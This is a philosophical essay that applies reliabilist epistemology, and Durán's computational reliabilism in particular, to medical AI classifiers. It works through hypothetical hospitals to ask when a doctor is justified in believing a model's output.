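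*The reliability problem for reliabilism* (Frise, 2017) quotes a later paper in which Goldman leaned towards frequency, proposing to judge a process first by its record in the actual world. According to Frise, William Alston was instead sympathetic to counting what happens in possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) near our own. Alston also treated a process's record as a guide to its reliability, not as the reliability itself. Engineers treat test scores in the same way. The 1,900 right answers at hospital A are evidence of how the classifier would do on other images from the same source.

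A propensity still depends on the conditions. The classifier has one propensity to be right about hospital A's mix of images and another for hospital B's, so a reliabilist who prefers propensities still needs a range. Juan Comesaña avoids needing one by treating reliability as a logical relation between evidence and belief, which is the same in all circumstances. Frise objects that we could then learn a process's reliability only from its record, which again requires a range, or from our intuitions about which beliefs are justified, which the theory was supposed to explain. Comesaña's proposal would also make the difference between the two hospitals irrelevant, although such differences were a large part of the reason for being an externalist.

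### The new evil demon problem

Stewart Cohen published the best-known argument about which cases count toward reliability in the early 1980s. Graham's version, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, has two characters. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, in another possible world, has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat while a supercomputer feeds them to her. Nearly everything Vicki believes about her surroundings is false, and she cannot discover this.

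If we count successes in the believer's own world, Norma's beliefs are justified and Vicki's aren't. Many philosophers think this is plainly wrong. In their view, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, a victim like Vicki knows nothing but is no less justified than you are. Some internalists conclude that reliability has nothing to do with justification.

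The earlier case of the two doctors is a milder version of the problem. The doctors, Amin and Brandt, have the same training and experiences and have read the same test report. Amin works at hospital A, where nothing has changed. Brandt works at hospital C, which had the same patients and equipment as A until last night, when a supplier altered the software that sharpens C's images before they reach the classifier. Nobody can see the difference on the screen, but the classifier at C is now right only 55% of the time. If Amin is justified in believing the output, is Brandt?

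In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (2019), Graham uses "demon world" broadly enough to cover undetectable abnormalities in someone's surroundings, and hospital C has one. Brandt is better off than Vicki, because more than half of Brandt's beliefs are true and the hospital could discover the fault by having radiologists label a few hundred images. But Brandt has exactly the same reasons as Amin to believe the output.

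Unlike Norma and Vicki, the two doctors also live in the same world. A reply to Cohen that changes only the world in which we count successes will therefore treat Amin and Brandt alike, whether or not it should.

### Denying that the deceived are justified

Some reliabilists accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. Graham, following Ernest Sosa, calls this the "heroic" response and counts Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor among its defenders. They usually grant that Vicki is rational, and they suspect that critics have confused rationality with justification. Others say Vicki is blameless. Beddor illustrates this with a driver who is doing 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone, but whose speedometer has just broken and shows 59. The driver is speeding but has a good excuse.

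Beddor doubts that a demon's victim is merely excused for their beliefs. When someone has the experience of sipping coffee, it would be odd for them to believe they aren't sipping coffee, or to have no opinion. The victim seems to believe what they should. The heroic response also implies that many people confuse justification with something else, and Beddor sees little independent evidence that they do.

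The response is more convincing for Brandt than for Vicki, because a doctor can hold off believing a classifier and order a CT scan, while Vicki can't stop relying on her senses. The response is still uncomfortable, because Amin had the same option as Brandt and at least as much reason to take it.

Lyons argues that Vicki's inferences from her false beliefs can still be conditionally reliable, which is worth something even if her conclusions are unjustified. Beddor replies that someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art can very reliably infer that both are true, but deserves little credit for doing so.

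Brandt may not get even this much. If Brandt goes straight from "the classifier reports an effusion" to "the patient has an effusion", the premise is true but the conclusion is true only 55% of the time, so the inference is unreliable. If Brandt also assumes that the classifier is usually right at hospital C, the inference is good, but that premise is false.

### Counting in other worlds

Reliabilists who want Vicki to be justified have to count successes outside Vicki's world. Goldman's simplest suggestion was to count them in the actual world, where perception is reliable. Cohen had a counterexample to this too, in which aliens in another possible world detect distant events by clairvoyance waves, much as we detect objects by light. The aliens' beliefs seem justified even though clairvoyance doesn't work in the actual world.

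Hospitals A and B are both in the actual world, so on this view all their cases are counted together. If they are the only users and read equal numbers of images, the combined rate is 90.5%, and the doctor at B meets a 90% standard. If hospital B then doubled its intake, the combined rate would fall to 89%, and the doctor at A would lose justification although nothing at A had changed. Counting cases in the believer's world gives the same result, since that is also the actual world.

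In 1986 Goldman proposed counting successes in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. He gave this up two years later. Graham's objections include that it is unclear whose beliefs count, and that the beliefs might be unjustified or contradict each other. The proposal also doesn't help with the doctor at hospital B. Few people have any general beliefs about how many X-rays are portable, so most hospitals resemble A in some normal worlds and B in others.

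Indexical reliabilism, which Sosa and Comesaña developed, makes the range of cases depend partly on who is speaking. In Comesaña's version, "Vicki is justified" can mean that Vicki's process is reliable in the speaker's world, which is true when we say it, or that it is reliable in Vicki's world, which is false. This would explain why people are inclined both to call her justified and to deny it.

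Graham objects that on the reading meant to help, Vicki would be wrong to call her own beliefs justified. Similarly, Beddor points out that a demon who looked at our world and called our perceptual beliefs unjustified would be right. A defender can reply that we have no clear intuitions about what such remarks mean in distant worlds. Ask Zaar (2024) argues in *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* that until someone explains how the words "actually reliable" can have both readings, the theory risks collapsing into the claim that there are two concepts of justification.

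Because the doctors share a world, indexing to worlds can't separate them either. Indexing to hospitals could separate them, but it has a problem. If a radiologist at A told a colleague at B that B's doctor is justified, and the colleague denied it, both would be right, even though they would think they were disagreeing.

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, use a much wider range, asking whether a process would be reliable across a broad range of possible worlds. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, discusses their main pair of examples, which are set in a district full of fake barns. Athena has long experience of real barns and mistakes many of the fakes for them. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. By coincidence, the real barns in the district are exactly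 the yellow buildings, so Fortuna is always right about which buildings there are barns. Yet Athena seems justified rather than Fortuna, and Athena's method is the one that would work in most other places.

To be reliable over this range, a classifier would have to do well at many possible hospitals, with other scanners, software and patients. The networks that Rafferty and Rajan tested did much worse when the images came from a different collection. By this standard, Amin might be no more justified than the doctor at B or Brandt. Graham has objected that the standard is also too strict for perception. Some birds recognise their mates by beak colour, which works where they live but would fail in many other places.

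### The conditions in which a process acquired its function

Graham's own theory counts successes in normal conditions, which it defines by the history of the process rather than by what anyone believes. Faria (2017), in *Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo gênio maligno*, also prefers normal conditions to indexical reliabilism as an answer to the new evil demon problem.

The definition starts from Larry Wright's account of functions. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a noise, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping. Functions can come from natural selection, trial-and-error learning, or helping to keep an organism alive. A process's normal conditions are those in which it worked when it acquired its function. Human perception acquired the function of reliably producing true beliefs in surroundings without supercomputers and vats, and it is reliable in those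 conditions even if Vicki is no longer in them.

This view still has to explain why success in normal conditions should matter in the vat. Graham compares the problem to carrying Scottish banknotes in New Jersey, where the fact that they would buy coffee in Glasgow doesn't make them worth anything. Tyler Burge, who also counts reliability in normal conditions, says that people don't lose their justification by unknowingly entering a place that produces illusions. Graham agrees but thinks this only asserts what needs explaining.

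Graham's solution is to distinguish grades of justification. A belief has grade one if it comes from a process that has the function of reliably producing true beliefs and is functioning normally. It has grade two if the process is also in normal conditions. Vicki's perception is like a car on a mechanic's lift, which can be in perfect working order even though it can't take you anywhere, so her beliefs have grade one but not grade two. Graham counts grade one as real justification because "functioning normally" means working in the way that led to reliable success when the process acquired its function.

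Graham writes about perception, but Buijsman suspects that the theory also covers learned models. Training keeps the weights that reduce errors, so one could say that a classifier acquires the function of labelling images correctly in conditions like those of its training data. Amin's belief would then have both grades and Brandt's only the first. This explains well why Brandt's case is hard to decide, although grade one is compatible with being wrong 45% of the time. The doctor at hospital B has grade two only if a hospital with mostly portable images is similar enough to the source of the training data, and the theory doesn't specify how similar it must be.

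Buijsman also worries that training data often leave out normal cases. If a self-driving car's training images include no stop signs with tape on them, it would be strange to call taped signs abnormal. The designers' intentions are no better a guide to what is normal, since designers may hope for more or less than the model can do. The language model GPT-3 turned out to be good at tasks its designers hadn't planned for, and the lack of planning alone shouldn't make its users' beliefs unjustified.

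Beddor raises another difficulty, the victim who has always lived in a demon world. If neither the victim nor any ancestor ever saw anything real, the victim's vision never acquired the function of tracking the world, so the victim's beliefs have neither grade. Graham accepts this. The same would hold for a classifier whose training labels were so bad that it never learned to detect the disease.

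### Counting similar cases

Buijsman proposes counting reliability over cases like the one in question, wherever they occur. The argument has three premises. First, people sometimes form justified beliefs by simply accepting a model's output. Second, almost every model is unreliable when all possible inputs are counted. Third, narrower process types can't explain why these beliefs are justified, because the accounts that allow such types end up separating true beliefs from false ones. Buijsman concludes that reliability must be counted over a smaller range of inputs.

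The second premise is easy to support. Most possible combinations of pixels look like static, and a model that must output an object label will assign one to them anyway. Models have also failed on realistic pictures. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated images of vehicles and found that the networks of the time misclassified 97% of the possible poses, for example labelling an overturned school bus as a snowplow.

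These examples prove little against a reliabilist who counts actual frequencies. Nobody shows a hospital's classifier static, so such cases never enter its record. Programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph are better evidence, because companies sold them for use on everybody. When Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three of them in 2018, accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for darker-skinned women. A 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. But products from two other companies, Amazon and Kairos, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women, respectively. The original figures are out of date, but both audits found large differences between groups that an overall score would hide.

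Buijsman counts reliability only over cases that have similar inputs and involve beliefs with similar content. For a photograph of a white man, for example, the relevant inputs are mainly photographs of other white men. Success over these cases must also be non-accidental.

Lyons gives an example that seems to count against any small range. Someone multiplies two numbers by adding them. For positive whole numbers this works only when both are 2, since *mn* = *m* + *n* is equivalent to (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) = 1. Over a range that contains only 2 × 2, the method is perfectly reliable, but the belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is no better justified than the person's other answers. Buijsman replies that the range must have some minimum size and must not be chosen by looking at where the process succeeds. If both numbers can be anything from 1 to 4, the method gets one problem in 16 right. If the range is set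 by content, the method gets one of the five problems right for which either the person's answer or the correct answer is 4. The proposal therefore handles Lyons's example, although Buijsman doesn't say how large the minimum has to be.

The restriction on content has an odd consequence for the classifier. Suppose its 400 answers about portable images at hospital A divide up as follows:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
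|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports disease | 48 | 36 |
| Classifier reports no disease | 32 | 284 |

The classifier is right for 332 of the 400 patients, or 83%, as before. When it reports disease, it is right 48 times out of 84, or 57%. Buijsman counts every case in which the process produces a belief with the relevant content or should have produced one, which adds the 32 patients whose disease the classifier missed. The rate for the belief that a patient has the disease is then 48 out of 116, or 41%.

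Missed patients matter when measuring how well the classifier finds the disease, but it is less clear that they should count against a positive report. A classifier that flagged 20 of the 80 sick patients and nobody else would score only 25% on this measure, even though all its positive reports were true.

Similarity of inputs raises the question of who decides what is similar. Buijsman suggests using a distance measure and gives an example from work on explaining automated decisions:

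distance(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the value of the *k*th variable, such as age, and MADₖ is its median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. If the typical gap in age is 15 years, two patients 30 years apart differ by 2 on that variable. Dividing by MADₖ keeps a variable with large numbers, such as income, from outweighing the others.

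Somebody still has to choose the variables. For a portable image of a child, a measure that includes only the type of image gives the 83% rate for all portable images. If it also includes age, the range may shrink to the ten children, with a rate of 60%. Somebody also has to set the weight for the type of image by hand, because when a variable has only two values and one is more common, the median deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Comparing the images pixel by pixel is no better, because moving a picture slightly to one side can change most of its pixels, while a small collapsed lung changes only a few.

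A developer would prefer a measure that makes the classifier look good, and a patient would prefer one that picks out patients like them. Buijsman's rule against choosing by success excludes open cheating, but many honest measures remain, and they give different reliability rates. Choosing a range of cases is therefore about as hard as choosing a process type.

The requirement that success be non-accidental is meant to exclude Fortuna, who would otherwise be justified if the district were large enough to fill the whole range. Buijsman suggests that success is non-accidental when it results from calibration, such as evolution or training, but leaves a full account to future work. The network that associates chest drains with disease meets the requirement as it stands. Relying on drains reduced its errors in training, so its success on images with drains is not accidental.

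On Buijsman's view, the mix of images at hospital B does not affect the reliability of any particular belief. If we set content aside, a belief about a standard image there has the rate for standard images, 98%, and a belief about a portable image has the rate for portable images. Brandt's belief is unjustified because the images most like Brandt's have all been through the altered software. Buijsman accepts this kind of result, holding that Athena would also lack justification in a large enough district of fake barns, even if her belief were the only rational one.

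### Reliability over time

The right answer for the same input can change over time. Buijsman gives the example of fraud detection systems, which used to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, many honest people started making such purchases. These looked the same as the earlier ones, so a measure of similarity that ignores dates would count old and new cases together.

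Frise argues that every version of reliabilism needs a rule for which period counts toward a process's reliability, and that no such rule is satisfactory. He considers five options. To see how they differ, suppose a hospital uses a classifier for ten years, on the same number of patients each year. It is right 95% of the time in the first four years and 60% after that, and the standard for reliability is 80%.

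| What has to meet the standard | Belief formed in year 2 | Belief formed in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The total to date, at every point in the ten years | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| The total at one special time, here the end of year 10 | Unjustified (74%) | Unjustified (74%) |
| The rate in one fixed period, here years 1 to 4 | Justified (95%) | Justified (95%) |
| The total up to the time of the belief | Justified (95%) | Justified (83%) |
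| The rate around the time of the belief | Justified (95%) | Unjustified (60%) |

Only the last option gives sensible verdicts in both years. Under the first two, the classifier's later failures make beliefs unjustified even if they were formed while it was working well. Under the third and fourth, its early success makes beliefs justified even if they were formed after it had gone wrong.

Frise has three objections that apply even to the last option. One is that it would let us learn about the future too easily. We are confident that perception will always justify beliefs. If justification requires perception to be reliable at the time, we could conclude by reflection alone that people will never spend most of their lives in machines that feed them false experiences. This objection is serious for perception but weaker for a classifier, since nobody is sure in advance that a particular classifier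 will always justify belief.

The other two objections concern processes close to the threshold. A single true or false output can move such a process across the threshold and so change whether every belief it produces is justified. Its reliability can also cross the threshold repeatedly, so that beliefs formed minutes apart differ in justification for reasons no one could notice. A classifier with a steady 80% chance of being right, used on 100 patients a month, will typically classify between 76 and 84 of them correctly. If the threshold is 80% and we count monthly frequencies, its users will repeatedly gain and lose justification while the classifier and the patient population stay the same.

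A propensity of 80% doesn't fluctuate in this way, and if justification comes in degrees, a change of a few points matters little anyway. Frise replies that propensities need a time span too, because other possible worlds also have a past and a future. *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* defends reliabilism, arguing that Frise's case either relies on premises he gives no good reason to accept or reopens older disputes.

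A natural choice is to judge a classifier's reliability by what it would do with the kind of images now arriving. This deals with the fluctuations, but it requires a date from which "now" begins. For Brandt, that date is last night, when the supplier altered the software, and nobody at hospital C knows about the change.

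## Computational reliabilism and its reliability indicators

Brandt can't measure how often the classifier at hospital C is right, but could find out who built it, how they tested it and what other radiologists think of it. Such facts are central to Juan Durán's computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman, Durán treats the algorithm, together with the people and practices around it, as the process. A person is justified in believing the output if this system is reliable. The evidence that it is reliable comes from methods, metrics, competences and research practices, which Durán calls reliability indicators.

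### From computer simulations to medicine

Computational reliabilism began as a theory about computer simulations. If people had to check every step of a simulation before believing its results, they could believe almost no simulation. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that the simulation only has to be reliable. Their principle is that a person's belief in a proposition about a simulation's results is justified if the belief results from a reliable simulation. They acknowledge that this is almost the same as Goldman's principle, but restricted to simulations.

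Durán and Formanek's main amendment to Goldman's reliabilism concerns the procedures for checking a simulation. Goldman requires a process to be reliable, but doesn't require anyone to show that it is. Durán and Formanek object that this can't explain why scientists put so much work into testing, or how to judge the tests. They therefore bring back the "JJ principle", which requires a method to be justified before it can justify anything, but they apply it only at a second step. A scientist can believe a simulation's result without justifying each of its steps, but must have reasons for thinking that the tests of the simulation are reliable. Those reasons may depend on further procedures, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of justification ends. The amendment also moves the theory some way towards internalism, because it requires reasons that a person can give.

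Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world. Durán and Formanek consider these methods stronger than expert opinion because they draw on mathematics.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether differently built models agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individuals and one that treated each region as a well-mixed population. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population affected. Both started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in those.
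- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed. A technique that worked in one field may still fail in another.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose a model's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. On its own this is a weak source, since experts can be idiosyncratic, but it matters more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

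Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medical AI. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing the output of a reliable algorithm even if nobody can survey its workings. They add that a justified belief in the output doesn't by itself justify acting on it, since the doctor still has to consider what would be good for the patient.

Some of the four sources carry over from simulations to learned models better than others. A simulation implements equations that scientists already had reasons to accept, so verifying that the program solves them is useful. Scientists have no such equation for what an effusion looks like. Engineers can verify that the software multiplies a classifier's weights correctly, but this doesn't show that the weights let it identify effusions accurately. Trust in the classifier therefore depends much more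 on validation, which hospital B lacks.

### The current definition and the three types of indicator

The current version, in Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026), covers algorithms in general. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time, which requires its makers and users to have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it according to a range of reliability indicators.

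This principle has "if and only if" where the 2018 version had "if". Taken literally, the new wording means that a doctor who confirms an unreliable program's output with a CT scan still isn't justified in believing it. Durán presumably means only the justification that comes from the algorithm. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, describes the theory as frequentist, but the 2026 chapter favours propensity across "an appropriate range of cases" (Alston's phrase). It doesn't specify which range is appropriate, so the problem of choosing one remains.

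Durán now sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and tolerance to changes of setting. If a program predicts how a disease will progress, for example, researchers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Indicators can also count against a system. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of software errors. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

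The second type is computer-based scientific practice, meaning how well the system incorporates the concepts, theories and expertise of its field. Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in 2020 to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. It drew on a graph of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a version that reaches a similar result by analysing data without any of this knowledge, and thinks researchers shouldn't believe that result until clinical trials and other medical knowledge support it.

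The third type is the social construction of reliability, which covers how scientists and others debate, test, and accept or reject a system and its outputs. After the researchers proposed baricitinib, other doctors warned that it could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on its use. Durán's other example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically correct, but it reflected the different care these patients received. Doctors had assumed the model compared patients who received the same care, and they would have been badly misled if they had taken "low risk" to mean that asthma patients needed less treatment.

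Durán regards technical performance and good scientific practice as necessary but not sufficient, even together. Yet no single indicator is decisive, and how much each counts depends on the context. Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict, so two hospitals could agree on every fact about a classifier and still disagree about whether it is reliable.

### The contrast with transparency

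Durán argues mainly against the view that people should justify an algorithm's outputs by making its workings visible. On this view, as Durán defines it, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. One tool for showing this is LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

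Durán calls transparency "internal" and computational reliabilism "external", but means internal or external to the algorithm, not to the believer's mind. A reason can be outside the algorithm but in the mind, as when a radiologist has read a validation study. Someone could therefore reject transparency as a requirement and still be an internalist.

Durán and Jongsma argue that transparency only moves the problem to the explanation. Suppose a second program, *P*, explains the output of an opaque classifier, *A*, by showing a doctor a heat map. However persuasive the heat map is, the doctor needs a reason to believe that it shows what *A* did. If *P* is opaque too, the doctor needs another explanation for *P*, and so on.

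This is a good objection to treating a heat map as proof, but a similar one applies to indicators. A validation study is only as good as its labels, and somebody must have reasons to trust those labels. Durán and Formanek couldn't find where this chain of reasons ends. A strict reliabilist can end it by denying that the doctor needs to show that anything is reliable. A defender of transparency could end the chain in the first objection the same way, by requiring only that *P* be reliable.

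Durán and Jongsma write in *Response to our reviewers* that the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency were among the commentators' most prominent worries. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) later soften the contrast between the two in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, where they treat access to a system's internal workings as one contribution to its reliability profile, though often an optional one.

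### The face classifier

Durán's test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people convicted of or wanted for crimes. They trained the network to predict from a person's face which group the person belonged to, and it scored 0.954.

The figure of 0.954 is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen member of the criminal group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other group. Durán mistakenly takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, 0.954 corresponds to about 88% correct answers.

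Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level. This suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. The test doesn't show whether the difference was in the people's faces or in how the photographs were taken and collected, although Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing.

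Durán argues that the score, however high, does not justify Wu and Zhang in believing that anyone is a criminal, because developers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. A wrong theory can also predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets despite being wrong about how they move. Durán adds that what counts as criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and that the network had no connection to criminology, psychology or any other research on crime.

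A pure reliabilist, who thinks that only the rate of true beliefs matters, can agree up to a point. If Wu and Zhang chose convenient data, their score may overestimate the network's accuracy elsewhere. The share of flagged people who belong to the criminal group also depends on how common that group is in the population. Suppose the network correctly identifies 88% of the criminal group and 88% of the others. In the original sample, where about 40% of people are in the criminal group, about 83% of those it flags belong there. In a population where only 1% of people are in that group, the figure is about 7%. The labels also record convictions and warrants, so the network could predict them well without accurately identifying people who have committed crimes.

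But a pure reliabilist has to accept that accuracy makes a difference. Suppose the network were right 95% of the time about who had a conviction, in every population where anyone might use it. Beliefs formed by trusting it would then be justified under Goldman's main clauses, even if nobody could explain its success. A reliabilist could resist this by appealing to his clause about defeaters, since people who know that no accepted theory links the shape of a mouth to crime have a reason to doubt the output. However, a long enough run of successes in varied populations would outweigh that reason.

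Durán could also reply that success means more than truth. The 2026 definition counts an output as a success if it is "scientifically valid", and Durán understands truth as adequacy for the purpose at hand. If an output must fit established science to be a success, the face classifier fails regardless of its accuracy. But that verdict then depends mostly on a view about good science rather than on reliability. Conee and Feldman's conditions on solving the generality problem rule out this kind of reliance on other standards.

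The 2025 preprint of Durán's chapter, *Beyond transparency*, states that reliability is "not exclusively assessed" by predictive accuracy, but the published version drops "exclusively". The preprint's wording fits better with Durán's view that technical performance is necessary.

### The indicators at hospital B

Most of what supports the classifier at hospital B comes from somewhere else:

| Indicator | Gathered at A | Available at B |
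|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled images | 95% of 2,000 | None, since B has no labels |
| Accuracy by kind of image | 98% standard, 83% portable | Only the mix, 80% portable |
| Correct installation | Outputs for the 2,000 images | B can run the same images and compare |
| Suitable definition of the disease | The rules used for labelling | B's radiologists can compare them with their own |
| History of use | Successes and failures at A | None yet |
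| Expert and social scrutiny | Opinions of A's radiologists | Can begin at once |

If A shares its test images, B can check that it has installed the same classifier and that the program runs properly. B's radiologists can also judge whether A's definition of the disease matches theirs. Both checks are indicators of reliability, but neither measures how well the classifier performs on B's patients. Measuring that would require the radiologists to establish the right answers for a sample of B's images, which would give B labels.

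Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The 2026 chapter gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Durán reports that it succeeded in the United States, although journalists found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. A good record in one country is therefore weak evidence that doctors elsewhere will find a program's advice acceptable. The advice itself may not have been worse abroad, because the comparison measures agreement with doctors, who can be wrong and whose practices differ between countries.

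*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses errors that appear when an algorithm's surroundings change, however well it did before. For example, a program that recognises people by the shape of their mouths will probably fail when they wear masks. Durán argues that serious errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. At hospital B the missing indicator is easy to name, but the doctor can't learn from this whether the classifier makes more mistakes there.

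### Whether indicators make a system reliable

Durán writes that indicators either have a "reliability-conferring property" or serve as means of conferring reliability, but declines to commit to a metaphysical view. The preprint mentions only the property. The choice of view matters because an indicator could be part of what reliability is or merely evidence of it.

Suppose first that being reliable just means having the right indicators. The doctor at B could then be justified because the developers followed good practice and experts approved of the classifier, even if it was usually wrong about B's patients. A classifier that nobody had tested would be unreliable even if it never made a mistake. At Hospital C, nobody tested the classifier again after the software change, so the system lacks an indicator that it should have. It would lack the same indicator if the change had made the classifier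 more accurate. The result is even stranger here, because Brandt's justification would depend on the missing test and not on the 55% success rate.

If indicators are only evidence, the doctor at B is justified as long as the classifier is right often enough on the relevant range of cases, whether or not anyone at B has collected indicators. The indicators matter to someone who wants to find out whether the doctor is justified. This reading keeps the link between reliability and truth, but it makes part of the 2026 definition redundant. If a system's outputs are true most of the time, it is reliable, and the requirement that people built and maintained it in line with indicators adds only advice on how to get such a system.

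Durán's example of a microscope suggests a third possibility, that indicators are evidence of reliability and some of them also help to produce it. People trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics to design and calibrate it. Calibration makes the instrument work better, but it isn't the same thing as working well. Similarly, careful labelling can make a classifier more accurate, whereas scoring it on 2,000 images only measures how accurate it already is.

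The evidential reading is the more plausible one, and it allows a simple check on what an indicator is worth at B. If *E* is the indicator and *R* is the hypothesis that the classifier is reliable at B, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(*E* | *R*) / P(*E* | not *R*).

A ratio well above 1 supports reliability, and a ratio of 1 means that the indicator is no help. Hospital A's test score is evidence against the classifier being useless everywhere, because a useless classifier would be unlikely to score 95%. But if the only remaining doubt is whether something about Hospital B's scanners makes the classifier less accurate, the score at A would have been the same either way, so the ratio for that question is 1. Adding more indicators from A doesn't help if they would all have been the same either way too.

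### Teams of doctors and machines

Doctors usually look at the image themselves before accepting a classifier's output, so Ferrario and colleagues apply the theory to the doctor and the AI system working together. In their version, a third party, such as a patient or a regulator, is justified in believing the team's prediction if and only if a reliable interaction between the human and the AI produced it.

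One indicator of such reliability is complementarity, which means that the team does better than either member alone. With *L* for the average loss on a set of labelled cases, the condition is

*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}.

Suppose that on the 400 portable images at hospital A, the classifier alone makes 68 mistakes (17%), a radiologist alone makes 60 (15%), and the radiologist makes 40 (10%) when consulting the classifier. The team achieves complementarity because its error rate is five percentage points lower than that of its better member, the radiologist.

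Durán leaves open whether reliability indicators in general constitute reliability or are only evidence of it. Ferrario and colleagues answer this question for complementarity, which they call "evidential rather than constitutive". Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because a team that includes a perfect AI can be reliable but can't do better than the AI alone. It isn't sufficient either, because a team that is wrong 40% of the time achieves complementarity if its members are each wrong 45% of the time. It is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than 100 studies, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that on prediction tasks, human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI alone.

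An improvement may also be too small to justify its cost. Ferrario and colleagues subtract λ*c* from the gain, where *c* is the cost of the interaction and λ is the smallest gain per unit of cost the institution considers worthwhile. If the radiologist spends an extra minute on each image and the hospital wants at least two points of improvement per minute, the net gain is 5 − 2 = 3 points. With three extra minutes it is 5 − 6 = −1, and the hospital would do better to have the radiologist work alone.

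This extension may help hospital B, because an unreliable AI system can still be part of a reliable team if the rules for using it limit the effect of its errors. For example, radiologists could form their own opinion first and ask for a second review whenever the classifier disagrees. But complementarity is measured afterwards, using labels, so B can't tell whether its own teams achieve it. Results from A would concern different doctors as well as different images.

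Ferrario and colleagues list other indicators that address this more directly, including tests on outside data, separate results for subgroups, and rules for when not to use a system. In one of their examples, a forensic laboratory uses a voice-comparison program only on recordings whose length, language and quality fall within the conditions for which the laboratory has tested the program. Hospital B could similarly use the classifier only on standard images. That would exclude the images on which the classifier did worst at A, but also four-fifths of B's images, and B would still be assuming that its standard images are like A's.

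## Objections to computational reliabilism and the replies

Hospital B has a list of facts in the classifier's favour but no labels. Some critics of computational reliabilism doubt that any such list can justify a doctor in believing the classifier's output about a patient. Others think the theory fails to account for how serious an error is, who is reading the output, or whether anyone should be using the classifier at all.

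### From good practice to true outputs

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises a problem of "warrant transmission". Warrant is whatever justifies a belief, and it transmits when the support for one claim carries over to another claim inferred from it. Fred Dretske gives an example in which it doesn't carry over. A zoo visitor sees a striped, horse-like animal and has good reason to believe that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a painted mule. But the animal's appearance gives the visitor no reason to rule out a painted mule, which would look the same.

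Applied to hospital B, an argument of this kind would run as follows:

1. The indicators from hospital A directly support claims about A and the developers, for example that the labelling was careful and that the classifier was right about 95% of the test images.
2. These claims support a belief about a patient at B only if classifiers with such a history are usually right about patients like B's.
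3. The indicators would be the same whether or not that is so.
4. The indicators therefore can't justify the belief on their own.

The third premise is too strong. Durán holds that indicators contribute to reliability in degrees and that no set of them guarantees it, so they only have to make it more likely that the classifier works at B. Careful development presumably makes this more likely. Suppose four in five classifiers developed this carefully classify 90% of images correctly at a new hospital, and the rest classify only 60% correctly. A doctor who knows nothing else should expect the classifier to be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of the time. But to arrive at "four in five", somebody must have tested many such classifiers at new hospitals, and the evidence from hospital A doesn't include those tests.

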